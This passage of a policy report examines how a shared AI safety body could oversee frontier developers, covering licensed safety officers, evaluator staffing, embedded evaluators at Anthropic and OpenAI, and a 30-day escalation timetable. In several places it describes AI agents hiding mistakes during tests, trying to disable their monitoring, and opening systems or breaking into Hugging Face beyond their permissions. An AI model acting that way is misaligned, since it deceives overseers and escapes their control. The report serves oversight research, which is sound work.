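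Thomas also wants to strengthen the safety staff who stay inside the companies. Each developer would designate safety officers, and those who sign off on required tests might need a licence from the organisation. Licensed officers would be personally accountable, because they could lose the licence for signing a false statement. They would also have less to fear from losing their jobs, because other developers would recognise the licence. Thomas compares this arrangement to the professional bodies that actuaries and lawyers belong to.

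A licence might help someone resist the kind of pressure that was applied before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch in 1986. The evening before, the head of engineering at the company that made the shuttle's booster rockets recommended against flying in such cold weather. A senior colleague told him to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and he changed his recommendation. A licensed safety officer in his position could have answered that signing would end her career. But her employer would still set her pay and could look for a more accommodating officer. The licence would work best if a developer had to explain to the shared body why it had replaced an officer who refused to sign.

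An officer who can sign or refuse to sign, but can't order more tests, may also be wrongly blamed and lose her licence for a danger her managers never let her investigate. She would need the right to see the evidence and to record an objection, as NASA's safety chief did in 2006.

The safety officers from all the companies would form a standing committee that could communicate directly with the organisation's board. Thomas models this committee on the Reliability and Security Technical Committee of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), the self-regulatory organisation that writes and enforces reliability standards for the power grid. Technical experts from the electricity industry sit on that committee and can warn NERC's board about new risks. A committee of AI safety officers could notice patterns that no single company would. If three officers have each seen a model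 hide its mistakes during testing, each may think it is an oddity of her own company's training until she hears from the other two.

Grid companies have a strong reason to be frank with one another because a failure on one part of the grid can black out neighbouring parts. But AI safety officers would be telling direct competitors about faults in unreleased products. They would need an agenda limited to safety, a lawyer in the room, and their employers' permission to describe unrepaired faults. The licence also depends on legal backing. A statute could bar developers from releasing a model without a licensed officer's signature. A voluntary body such as the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) could offer a certificate, but developers could still hire people without one.

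### SAFA's reported candidates

SAFA has no announced leaders. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, which relies on The Information's report of 24 September, lists two people whom the working group considered for each of the three senior positions:

- **Chief executive:** Sriram Krishnan, a former venture capitalist who advised the Trump administration on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden.
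- **Chair:** Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and David Friedberg, an entrepreneur and venture capitalist.
- **Scientific adviser:** Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises the US government's AI testing centre.

According to 李, some people on the list had not been formally approached, and it was unclear whether all of them were still under consideration. ETV Bharat reports that the companies had already contacted Krishnan and Prabhakar. None of the six is known to have accepted.

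The two candidates for chief executive seem to have been chosen largely for their ability to deal with Washington. They served different parties, which would help a body that hopes for government backing later. Neither has spent a career testing AI models, so the body would rely heavily on its scientific adviser.

Both candidates for that post know the subject very well, but each has a conflict of interest. Christiano recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation and would have to leave it before advising on OpenAI's models. Barnes would have to leave METR, which evaluates developers' models and has a team working inside Anthropic. Because SAFA is supposed to accredit evaluators, Barnes would probably also have to stay out of any decision about METR's accreditation for a year or two. Such conflicts are to be expected in a field with so few experts, and they don't make either candidate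 a bad choice. SAFA could manage them by publishing its rules before it makes the appointments, since rules written afterwards would tend to fit whoever had already been hired.

### How many people are enough

The best evidence that an advisory unit needs a minimum number of people comes from American hospitals. In the 1970s the Centers for Disease Control ran the Study on the Efficacy of Nosocomial Infection Control (SENIC; "nosocomial" means caught in hospital). Robert Haley and colleagues published the main results in 1985. They examined how a representative sample of 338 hospitals tried to prevent infections. They then used the records of more than 300,000 patients to compare infection rates in 1970 with those in 1975 and 1976, adjusting for other differences between the hospitals and their patients.

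The hospitals with the most effective programmes had reduced their infections by 32%. These programmes had several things in common:

- organised efforts both to track infections and to prevent them;
- a doctor with training in infection control who took an active part;
- at least one infection-control nurse for every 250 beds;
- a system for telling surgeons their own patients' infection rates.

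In hospitals without an effective programme, infections rose by 18% over the same period. Few hospitals had all the components, so the country was preventing only about 6% of its roughly two million hospital infections a year. Haley and colleagues estimated that the country could prevent another 26%, or about half a million, if every hospital adopted all the components.

Infection-control nurses are a good comparison for the body's staff because they usually can't give surgeons orders. They influence surgeons by watching them work, counting infections and explaining what they find, all of which takes time. The only infection-control nurse in a 1,000-bed hospital may spend the whole week counting infections and have no time to talk to anyone about them.

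SENIC was not an experiment, however. Hospitals that hired enough nurses may also have cared more about infection in other ways that the researchers couldn't measure. The nurses were one part of a package, so the 32% can't be credited to them alone. The right ratio can also change. In 2002 a panel of specialists recommended close to one infection-control professional for every 100 occupied beds because the job had grown, although this was expert opinion and not a measured effect. SENIC supports the general claim that an advisory unit with too few people may achieve very little, but it doesn't show how many people an AI safety body needs.

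A shared safety body would have to work out its own ratio from its workload. Suppose examining one frontier model takes eight people six weeks. If five developers each finish a model at about the same time, as competitors often do, the body needs 40 examiners at once. The body in the earlier example has exactly 40 under the strict recusal rule, so nobody would be left to repeat a disputed test or investigate an accident. The looser rule would leave about 16 to spare.

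The US government's testing centre is much further from having enough. CAISI recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to the Associated Press. At Thomas's benchmark, that would pay for ten engineers, enough to examine one model at a time, with nothing left for computers. Government salaries are much lower, so the centre can employ more people, but only experts who will accept a fraction of what a developer pays.

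The centre has also lost staff. Nobody has permanently replaced the director who resigned, so the head of its parent institute now does both jobs. The centre has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which critics fear could lead it to soften its findings. A private body would be better protected from such pressure, but it could lose its director and best testers just as quickly if its members cut the budget.

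A shortage of examiners can also make a legal requirement ineffective. OpenAI's blueprint for federal law would require developers to submit their models to the centre before release, but the centre could not block a model, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observes that the requirement would therefore be only as effective as the centre's capacity allowed. If five developers submitted models in the same six weeks and the centre could examine only one, the other four could legally release theirs untested.

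## Getting access to each developer and getting advice into its decisions

Even a well-staffed shared safety body can affect a release only if its examiners have access to the model and their findings reach someone who can postpone the launch. Each frontier developer decides on releases through its own procedure and negotiates outside access on its own terms, so the body would need slightly different arrangements with each one.

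### Who decides on a release

By December 2025, twelve AI companies had published policies on how they test models for severe risks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sorts dangerous abilities into two levels. A model with High capability could make an existing route to severe harm easier, for example by helping a novice produce a known biological weapon. OpenAI promises not to release such a model without adequate safeguards. A model with Critical capability could open an entirely new route to severe harm, and OpenAI promises safeguards during its development as well.

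GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, went through this procedure. Staff compiled the test results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel drawn from several parts of the company. The group concluded that the reasoning version of the model had reached the High level. Staff then compiled evidence about the safeguards into a second report, which the group also reviewed. The group only makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leadership can reject, and a committee of the board can reverse the leadership's decisions.

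The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared these arrangements across companies using the frameworks of 2025.

| Developer | Who advises | Who decides | Who oversees the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Safety Advisory Group | The company's leadership | The board's Safety and Security Committee, which can reverse the decision |
| Anthropic | The Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the safety policy | The chief executive and the same officer together | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, before the company goes ahead |
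| Google DeepMind | Staff who draw up a response plan when a model nears a danger threshold | One or more of three internal councils, which approve the plan | The AGI Safety Council, which reviews periodically how the framework is working |

The members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust hold no shares in the company and choose some of its directors. The table shows how Anthropic divided the roles under its 2025 policy. The company replaced that policy in February 2026 with one built around regular risk reports, so the people who sign may have changed. The other developers also revise their policies often, so a shared body should ask each developer to confirm in writing who currently decides.

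The differences affect where outside advice should go. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer was one of the two people who decided, so an evaluator could try to convince a decision-maker directly. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only advises, so an evaluator who convinces the whole group still hasn't convinced anyone who decides. But the group may ask outside experts for an opinion, which is an obvious way for a shared body to contribute. Google DeepMind is the hardest to approach, because an outsider can't tell in advance which of the three councils will handle a given model, and the Institute's comparison lists no committee of the parent company's board.

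Evaluators can also use the published thresholds to hold a developer to its commitments. If an evaluator's letter presents evidence that a model has reached OpenAI's High level, OpenAI must either dispute the evidence or show that its safeguards are good enough, because it has already promised to have such safeguards at that level. A developer has no such obligation when a letter only calls a model's behaviour "concerning".

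### When safety advice lost and when it prevailed

The best-known defeat for safety staff inside a frontier developer was over computing power. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI promised this work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years.

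Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get enough computing power and that safety had become a lower priority than products. Fortune, citing about half a dozen unnamed sources, reported that the team never received close to its share and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests. That August, Altman reaffirmed a pledge to devote at least 20% of OpenAI's computing resources to safety, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*.

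Altman's later pledge covers safety work in general, which could include routine filtering of a product's answers, whereas the original promise was for research on controlling far more capable systems. Even if OpenAI had kept the original promise, the team's share of the company's computing power would have shrunk. Suppose a company has secured 100 units of computing power and promises a safety team 20 of them over four years, or 5 a year. If the company uses 500 units in the fourth year, the team's share that year is 1%. Any promise of resources to a safety group, inside a company or shared between several, should therefore state an amount for each quarter and require the company to report what it delivered.

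In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, according to a Reuters report citing The Wall Street Journal. The decision followed internal safety tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do. An agent with this fault that had permission to repair one program might, for example, also open other systems on the same network.

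A bad test result doesn't show how OpenAI reached the decision. The Safety Advisory Group may have recommended it over objections, or the executives may have already favored it. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer, and a second similar accident would have been very expensive for the company, so caution was probably in its commercial interest too.

Leike's Superalignment team wanted a large, continuing share of a scarce resource to prepare for a danger that lay years away, while the Astra testers were advising on a specific fault in a product shortly before its launch. Advice like the testers' is probably much easier to act on, though two cases from one company can't establish this.

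### METR's team at Anthropic

Outside evaluators used to see mainly what a developer handed over. When METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage by AI models, it received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. An embedded evaluator works inside the company and can look for information that nobody thought to hand over.

In September 2026 Amodei promised that such evaluators could publish their main findings "without editorial control", and a few days later OpenAI endorsed their "editorial independence". But Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publications on 5 October, according to two people familiar with the negotiations cited in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets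 to competitors. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. OpenAI said that it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports.

By 8 October Anthropic's position had apparently softened. On 14 October METR published its own terms, which ask developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. CNA reports that Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day. Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, desks in its offices and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessors. They can't see customers' data, legally privileged documents or the models' architecture. METR could therefore discover that a model hides its mistakes but might not be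 able to trace this behavior to a design choice.

Anthropic also encourages its employees to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues who work on similar risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. These conversations may matter more than the laptops, because an employee who has noticed something odd can tell an evaluator what to ask about.

Anthropic is sorting its outside evaluators into three levels of access.

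| Level | What evaluators see | Who controls publication | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Material for one narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve the report | SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report |
| 2 | More information | The evaluators, but Anthropic can require redactions | None announced in October |
| 3 | Nearly what an employee sees | As at level 2 | METR |

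The redactions must fall into narrow categories agreed in advance. If METR thinks Anthropic has removed too much, it can say so publicly and describe the sort of material that is missing, but it can't reveal the material itself. No outsider settles the dispute. An agreement with a shared body could name a retired judge or another trusted person to read the disputed passage in private and rule within a few days.

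Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place permanently in the largest banks. The daily work is very similar, but METR works at Anthropic by invitation, whereas a bank can't remove its examiners.

METR has some protection against pressure. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, donors fund it and it takes no payment for evaluations, though developers give it free use of their models. In the six months to August 2026, it raised commitments of about $71 million. Anthropic can't threaten METR's budget, but it could still threaten to withdraw the access METR needs for its work.

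### What METR has been able to publish

METR has criticised Anthropic in public before. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had a chapter on AI systems that automate AI research, which relied partly on a survey of employees. METR (2026) reviewed the chapter in May and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." It objected to the survey's sample size and wording, among other things.

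Since October, METR has published reviews of two chapters of Anthropic's August risk report, one on dangerous behaviour in high-stakes settings and the other on automated research. On 5 November it also published the results of an 11-week investigation into how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own work. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR had read both the public and private versions of the August risk report and judged that the public one understated the acceleration.

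Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic used its right to redact to remove most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions, so readers have to trust METR's judgement more than METR would like. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. His statement, in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), adds that this investigation began earlier and is separate from the embedded team's work.

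McCandlish's argument about helping others go faster is serious and would apply to many findings about dangerous abilities. But a paragraph that would help competitors go faster can also be the main evidence that a company has crossed its own safety threshold. Whether Anthropic has done so is already in dispute. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the company has passed the threshold it calls "dramatic acceleration", based on her reading of the report and of Anthropic's policy. thezvi quotes her view in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow the acceleration. Anthropic promised its own account of where it stood against its policy. A shared body that could read the unredacted evidence from both sides could at least tell the public which view the evidence supported.

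### Whether OpenAI has kept its matching promise

On 12 September Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment to give evaluators employee-like access. By early December OpenAI had started an outside assessment programme but had not fully kept the promise.

METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, had already tried a version of the arrangement that summer. Each sent one researcher to OpenAI for three weeks to look for weaknesses in the company's system for monitoring its internal agents. OpenAI staff accompanied both researchers on site, and the laptops OpenAI issued them never left the building. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages of findings while the public received a broad summary. The two groups couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted from it.

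The four assessors whom OpenAI announced on 16 November have different tasks. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

- **Apollo Research** has a team of six for four months, to examine whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions and whether the company would notice.
- **METR** is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results.
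- **Transluce** has about six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's own tests, and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- **Goodfire** is studying what happens inside the models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

In some respects these assessors can see more than METR can at Anthropic, because OpenAI is willing to give them access to source code, training data and unfinished versions of its models when an assessment needs them. But their assessments cover much less. As thezvi points out, none of the four is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which is a main reason for having someone inside the company.

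Their contact with staff is also limited. OpenAI approves in advance the employees Apollo may talk to freely. According to Boise State Public Radio, if anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, though it can ask OpenAI to approve more people. An employee who wants to report a worry without telling management would have reason to avoid the team.

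Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report that it declined, which can be informative when the 'something' is a specific fact. OpenAI can't redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed called the programme a retreat from Altman's promise. Their criticism deserves attention because they had worked closely with METR on its report about Hugging Face, though they are also in a dispute with their former employer. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors bargain for small improvements in access after Altman had publicly promised far more. However, OpenAI plans to give Transluce about eight more weeks early in 2027, with information on how test results affect release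 decisions, which would bring an outsider much closer to those decisions.

### The White House Accord's auditors and committees

OpenAI presents the November programme as part of its commitments under the White House Accord of 29 September. On 3 December the six signatories agreed with the administration on dates for carrying it out, as CNA reports:

- **By 31 December 2026** each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It is also to announce how it will introduce controls that keep models from entering other computer systems in unexpected ways.
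- **By 31 January 2027** each company is to have minimum standards for those controls in place, and will "aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

The dates make it easy to check whether a company has hired someone and whether a committee has met, but they leave open how much the auditor can see, what happens if the auditor finds a fault, and who may read the result. The Accord gives no clear instructions for carrying out the reviews, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, a summary of Reuters' reporting. In an open letter, more than 200 researchers have asked for fully independent reviews, broad access to models, and protection for evaluators against retaliation by the companies.

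The Accord has no penalties for a company that misses a date or ignores its auditor's advice. Each company also chooses its own auditor. A company could hire a respected firm, let it read only policy documents, and truthfully announce on 31 December that it had kept its promise.

The board committees could be the Accord's most useful contribution to a shared body. If all the signatories set them up, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google will each have a group of directors whose job includes hearing about safety failures. The body could then write to the same kind of committee at every company, including Google, where it is otherwise least clear how to reach the top leadership. It should ask for the right to do this while the companies are still writing the committees' rules.

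### What an evaluator learns from seeing several developers

An evaluator hired by a single developer can study it closely but has nothing to compare it with. Suppose evaluators at three developers run the same 1,000 simulated jobs and count how often each developer's agent tries to switch off its monitoring. They find 20, 25 and 90 attempts. The third evaluator can't tell from that number alone whether the model is unusually dangerous or the test unusually provocative. Someone who sees all three results knows that this model tries to disable monitoring about four times as often as the other two. If all three models had scored near 90, the better guess would be a common weakness in how companies train agents, or a fault in the test.

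Comparing developers also helps the body persuade them. A developer will find it harder to dismiss a recommended safeguard as impractical if the body can report that two competitors already use it.

METR has come closest to this kind of work. In November 2025 METR (2025) announced a plan to assess the danger of losing control of AI systems at each company and to combine the results into public assessments of the whole industry. The first attempt, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), covered agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four let METR test internal models and read the models' written reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could then decide which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but they had no editorial control over its public report. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, no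 company had redacted anything important to the conclusions. Allowing such a statement is a small concession for a developer and greatly helps readers judge how far to trust the rest of the report.

Developers have also tested each other's models without a third party. Anthropic and OpenAI did this with their public models in the summer of 2025, as described in PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. Anthropic found two of OpenAI's reasoning models to be at least as well behaved overall as its own, but saw worrying behaviour in two general-purpose models. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models followed the order of priority among instructions well, but did less well at resisting attempts to get round their safeguards. Each company used its own tests, so the results weren't directly comparable. Both companies had released newer models by the time they published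 the results.

Secrecy limits how even a shared evaluator can use what it learns from several companies. One measure under discussion in October would stop evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. METR has teams at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a workable version of the rule would have to apply to individuals rather than whole organizations. A shared body with six people at each of three developers would then need 18 examiners, none of whom could compare what they saw across developers. METR already restricts its researchers to transcripts from models they have permission to see. A small central group would have to make the comparison, using scores and descriptions of methods but not the underlying secrets.

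That group would carry most of the espionage risk described earlier. METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other they systematically probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

Publishing comparisons without names doesn't solve the problem when there are so few companies. If the body announces that the three developers had 20, 25 and 90 attempts, each company recognises its own number. The two with low numbers each know that one of their two competitors has the dangerous model, and they will probably learn which one through industry gossip. The body would do better to agree with developers in advance on a few results that it will always publish by name, such as whether a model passed each common test, and keep the rest confidential.

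### Taking a disputed finding to the board in 30 days

METR's record suggests that outside reviews often arrive too late to affect a release. It published its risk report on four companies 64 days after the period the report covered, and the summary of its summer pilot at OpenAI 72 days after the work ended. METR can publish much faster when the format is settled beforehand. Its *Featured Research* dates its evaluation of GPT-5 to 7 August 2025, the day OpenAI launched the model. A shared body should therefore write its deadlines into each developer's access contract before any dispute arises.

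The timetable below, which no developer has agreed to, shows how an evaluator's disputed finding could reach the board and the public before a release on day 30.

| Day | What happens | How it could stall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The body sends the finding, the test records and a recommendation to the developer's safety group | The evaluators keep testing because they want to be certain |
| 4 | The safety group repeats the test and reports any errors | It asks for more tests without setting an end date |
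| 9 | The safety group advises the chief executive and attaches the body's own text | It passes on only a milder summary |
| 13 | The chief executive accepts the recommendation or refuses it in writing | No answer comes |
| 18 | The board's safety committee hears the body and the chief executive | The committee's next meeting is after the release |
| 20 | The committee decides and records its reasons | The directors don't understand the evidence and defer to management |
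| 24 | The developer requests redactions from the body's statement | Lawyers contest every sentence |
| 27 | The body publishes the finding and the developer's reply | The developer moves the release forward |

Suppose the evaluators find that in 60 of 1,000 simulated jobs, a new agent opened systems it had no permission to use. They recommend a repair that would take 14 days, plus three days of testing. By day 4 the safety group has shown that 20 of the 60 cases came from ambiguous instructions. The body accepts the correction and lowers its figure from 6% to 4%, but keeps its recommendation. The safety group disagrees and advises the chief executive to release the model on time with extra monitoring.

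If the chief executive sides with the body on day 13, the engineers finish the repair on day 27 and the tests on day 30, in time for the planned launch. If the chief executive refuses and the board overrules him on day 20, the work ends on day 37 and the launch slips by a week. The argument itself can therefore delay the launch, and managers will be tempted to tell the board that it is too late to change anything. The developer could avoid this by starting the repair on day 4 while the argument continues. The model would then be ready on day 21 whoever won, though the engineers might spend some time on work that proves unnecessary.

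The most important rule is that silence counts as a refusal. If the chief executive hasn't answered by the end of day 13, the finding goes to the board automatically, without anyone's permission. The bank studies described earlier weakly support this kind of direct line to the board. The committee must also agree to meet at short notice, because one that meets four times a year would miss most 30-day windows. Few directors can judge a dispute about test design, so they should be able to call an outside expert who works for neither side.

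The redaction stage needs equally firm limits. The developer should mark specific passages and name the agreed category for each, and the body should be free to publish anything left unmarked by day 24. Changes in presentation can matter as well as deletions. RBC-Ukraine reports that OpenAI altered the structure, tone and emphasis of the final report on the Hugging Face break-in and removed non-public data, although the researchers said the main conclusions had survived. The body should therefore write its own statement and let the developer attach a reply, with neither editing the other's text. For example, the body could announce that the agent exceeded its permissions in 4% of simulated jobs without explaining how to trigger that behaviour.

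If the board sides with the chief executive, the body can't stop the release unless its contract or a law gives it the power to delay. The developer could also avoid the timetable by releasing early, so the contract should require the developer to give notice of any new release date and bring the remaining deadlines forward in proportion.

A written reply to every recommendation makes each of these stages harder to evade. The reply should name the person who decided, give the reason, and describe what evidence would change the decision. In the example, the chief executive might write that the monitoring will catch at least 95% of unauthorised actions and that he would postpone the launch if a test showed less than 90%. Two engineers could then spend a few days running that test to settle the dispute about whether the model is "safe enough".

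Replies are also useful after the launch. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the repairs when they published. A shared body should have the right to return and check. If it finds that the monitoring in the example catches only 70% of unauthorised actions, the board will know how far to trust the chief executive's next assurance, and the body can ask the other developers whether they have relied on the same kind of monitoring.
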